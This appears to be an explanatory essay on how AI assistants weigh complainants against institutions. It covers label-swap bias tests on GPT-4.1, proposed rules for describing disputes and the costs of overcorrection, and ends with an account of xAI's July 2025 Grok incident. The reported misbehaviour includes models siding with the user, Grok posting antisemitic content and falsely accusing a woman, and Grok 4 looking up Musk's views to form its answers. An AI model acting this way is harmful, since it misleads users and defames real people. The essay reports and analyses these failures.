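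Christian and Mazor tried hiding the biasing information. They gave each dispute to a fresh copy of the model, with random letters in place of "my side" and "their side", and showed the copy's verdict to the original model before it answered. Some bias remained, as GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favored the user and 76% when it didn't.

The researchers had to supply the copy's verdict themselves, because models given a tool for consulting a copy seldom used it in these disputes and often left out necessary information when they did. Consulting a copy also makes answers slower and more expensive.

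The method did better against race and gender bias, which the researchers tested with yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. After seeing the copy's answer, neither model significantly favored any group. Telling GPT-4.1 to imagine that it didn't know the person's race and gender was much less successful and moved its answers more than twice as far from the answers it gave when it really didn't know.

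A tester can hide which party is the user by swapping two labels, but hiding which party is the hospital is much harder, because details such as a payroll department or 3,000 staff are likely to identify it. Removing those details would also remove information that might matter. A possible compromise is to ask a copy of the assistant about the evidence with as much of the parties' identities removed as possible, then reveal who they are and have it explain any change of mind. If it said that the hospital's record was more reliable because outside auditors check it, a reader could judge that reason. Nobody has tested this on disputes with institutions.

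### Writing rules that nobody has tested

A developer could also tell an assistant how to write about disputes. The rules might read:

> Say what each party stands to gain or lose. Use "found" only for conclusions reached by someone independent of both parties. Hold both sides to the same standard of proof.

Under the rule about stakes, an assistant would say that the hospital was reviewing its own conduct and could face penalties, which seems useful to a reader who would otherwise take the review as an outside judgment. But the rule could easily hurt the nurse more, because readers already expect a hospital to defend itself and may not have known that she missed a promotion. Wu and Shi found that one sentence about a grudge was enough to make a model attribute hostile motives to a whistleblower. A safer rule might have the assistant mention a party's motive only when the answer relies on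 that party's unsupported word. The assistant could then leave out the missed promotion when describing the nurse's photographs.

Separating denials from independent findings has a stronger justification, because a guilty hospital can issue a denial much more easily than it can pass a strict audit. Under this rule, "an internal review found no wrongdoing" becomes "the hospital says its own review found no wrongdoing". The change adds a few words and accuses nobody. Deciding who is independent is harder, for example when the hospital pays an outside law firm to investigate. Assistants would need to say who commissioned an investigation and what it examined, but that information often isn't public.

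An assistant that applied the same standard of proof to both sides would ask the hospital for its agency invoices if it asked the nurse for more photographs. It also wouldn't treat the hospital's accusation that she breached confidentiality as established while calling hers an allegation. The consequences would still be unequal, because an unresolved dispute would suit the hospital better. Some differences in standard are defensible, such as requiring stronger evidence before accusing a named person of a crime.

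Weight-of-evidence statements are the closest thing to these rules that researchers have tested on readers, and those experiments concerned scientific questions. Such rules might also overcorrect. When GPT-4.1 was told not to favor the user, it began to favor the other party. A rule against deferring to hospitals might likewise bias an assistant against them, and a developer could detect this only by running the label-swap test before and after adding the rule.

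### The costs of correcting too far

If assistants believed complainants more readily, they would support more true complaints but also more false ones. Suppose an assistant sees 1,000 complaints, of which 300 are true. It currently backs 40% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, or 120 true complaints and 35 false. After a correction, it backs 70% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, or 210 true complaints and 140 false. The assistant now backs 90 more true complaints and 105 more false ones.

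That might be a good trade if the true complaints concern dangerous hospitals and the false ones lead only to a quick inspection, but a bad one if the false ones name individual nurses as criminals. An assistant that better distinguishes strong evidence from weak could help people with real grievances while harming fewer others. This is a reason to prefer rules about describing evidence over making the assistant more sympathetic to complainants in general.

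A predictable sympathy for complainants would also invite abuse. A competitor, a political group or a dismissed employee could post the same accusation from dozens of accounts, and models are already easy to influence through repetition. Real complainants have little time to coordinate, so organizations pretending to be individuals may be best able to exploit such an assistant.

Correcting for this bias could also make an assistant too skeptical of experts. Health agencies, universities and standards bodies are institutions, and on most questions they know more than their critics. An assistant that learns from cases like the Post Office to distrust official statements might distrust them on vaccines, where the lone doctor was wrong. Complainants depend on institutions too. If the regulator finds in the nurse's favor, she needs people to believe it, and a general distrust of official sources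 would make that less likely.

### Grok's instruction to treat the media as biased

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI told its chatbot, Grok, to distrust one group of established sources, the media. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Grok's statement was true, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On July 6, xAI added instructions to Grok's system prompt to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.

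*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that a prompt from about two months earlier had already warned Grok against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media.

On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic stereotypes and called itself "MechaHitler". It also claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, linked her to an X account and falsely accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in recent floods in Texas. NPR found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, and the X account seemed unrelated to the woman.

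Many people linked these posts to the new instructions. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison called the lines about media bias and political incorrectness his "best guess" at the cause, and xAI removed the line about political incorrectness that same day. But on July 12, xAI gave a different explanation. It said an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025).

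Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* lists the three instructions that xAI blamed. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. The line about media bias wasn't one of the three. xAI said it had identified them through experiments, including *ablations*, in which researchers remove one part at a time and see what changes.

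The timing fits xAI's account, since the posts appeared during those 16 hours. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes Musk's explanation that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds more like sycophancy than distrust of the media. Willison found that xAI kept the line in the prompt for its next model, Grok 4, so the company apparently didn't consider it dangerous.

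This evidence doesn't rule out the instruction as a cause. xAI had a reason to prefer an accidental cause, and Willison noticed that at least one of the lines it blamed had never appeared in the prompts it published, so outsiders couldn't repeat the experiments. The instructions may also have interacted. Willison quotes the software developer Ian Bicking, who doubted that any change to a prompt could fully explain the behavior, because similar changes don't make other companies' models praise Hitler. If he is right, Grok's training was at least part of the cause.

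There is better evidence that xAI's prompts changed Grok's political answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that journalists asked Grok 41 political questions under prompts xAI had used at different times. By July 11, its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions. When asked who had been more violent since 2016, the May version declined to answer, while the early July version blamed the left. A version for businesses, without xAI's editorial instructions, gave more neutral answers. But the journalists changed whole prompts, so their results can't show how much the line about media bias contributed.

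Grok 4 also showed that a model told to distrust one authority may turn to another. Willison found that when users asked Grok for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for what Musk had said. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions, so it looked for the company's or Musk's. The company then instructed it to rely on "independent analysis", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

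An instruction like xAI's might not help people who complain about institutions. xAI's instruction covered opinions in the media, not statements from hospitals or employers. Newspapers are often the only organizations that check a complainant's story and publish it. An assistant that discounted a reporter's judgment about the nurse's photographs but accepted the hospital's press release would leave her worse off. Nobody seems to have tested Grok on such a case with and without the instruction.
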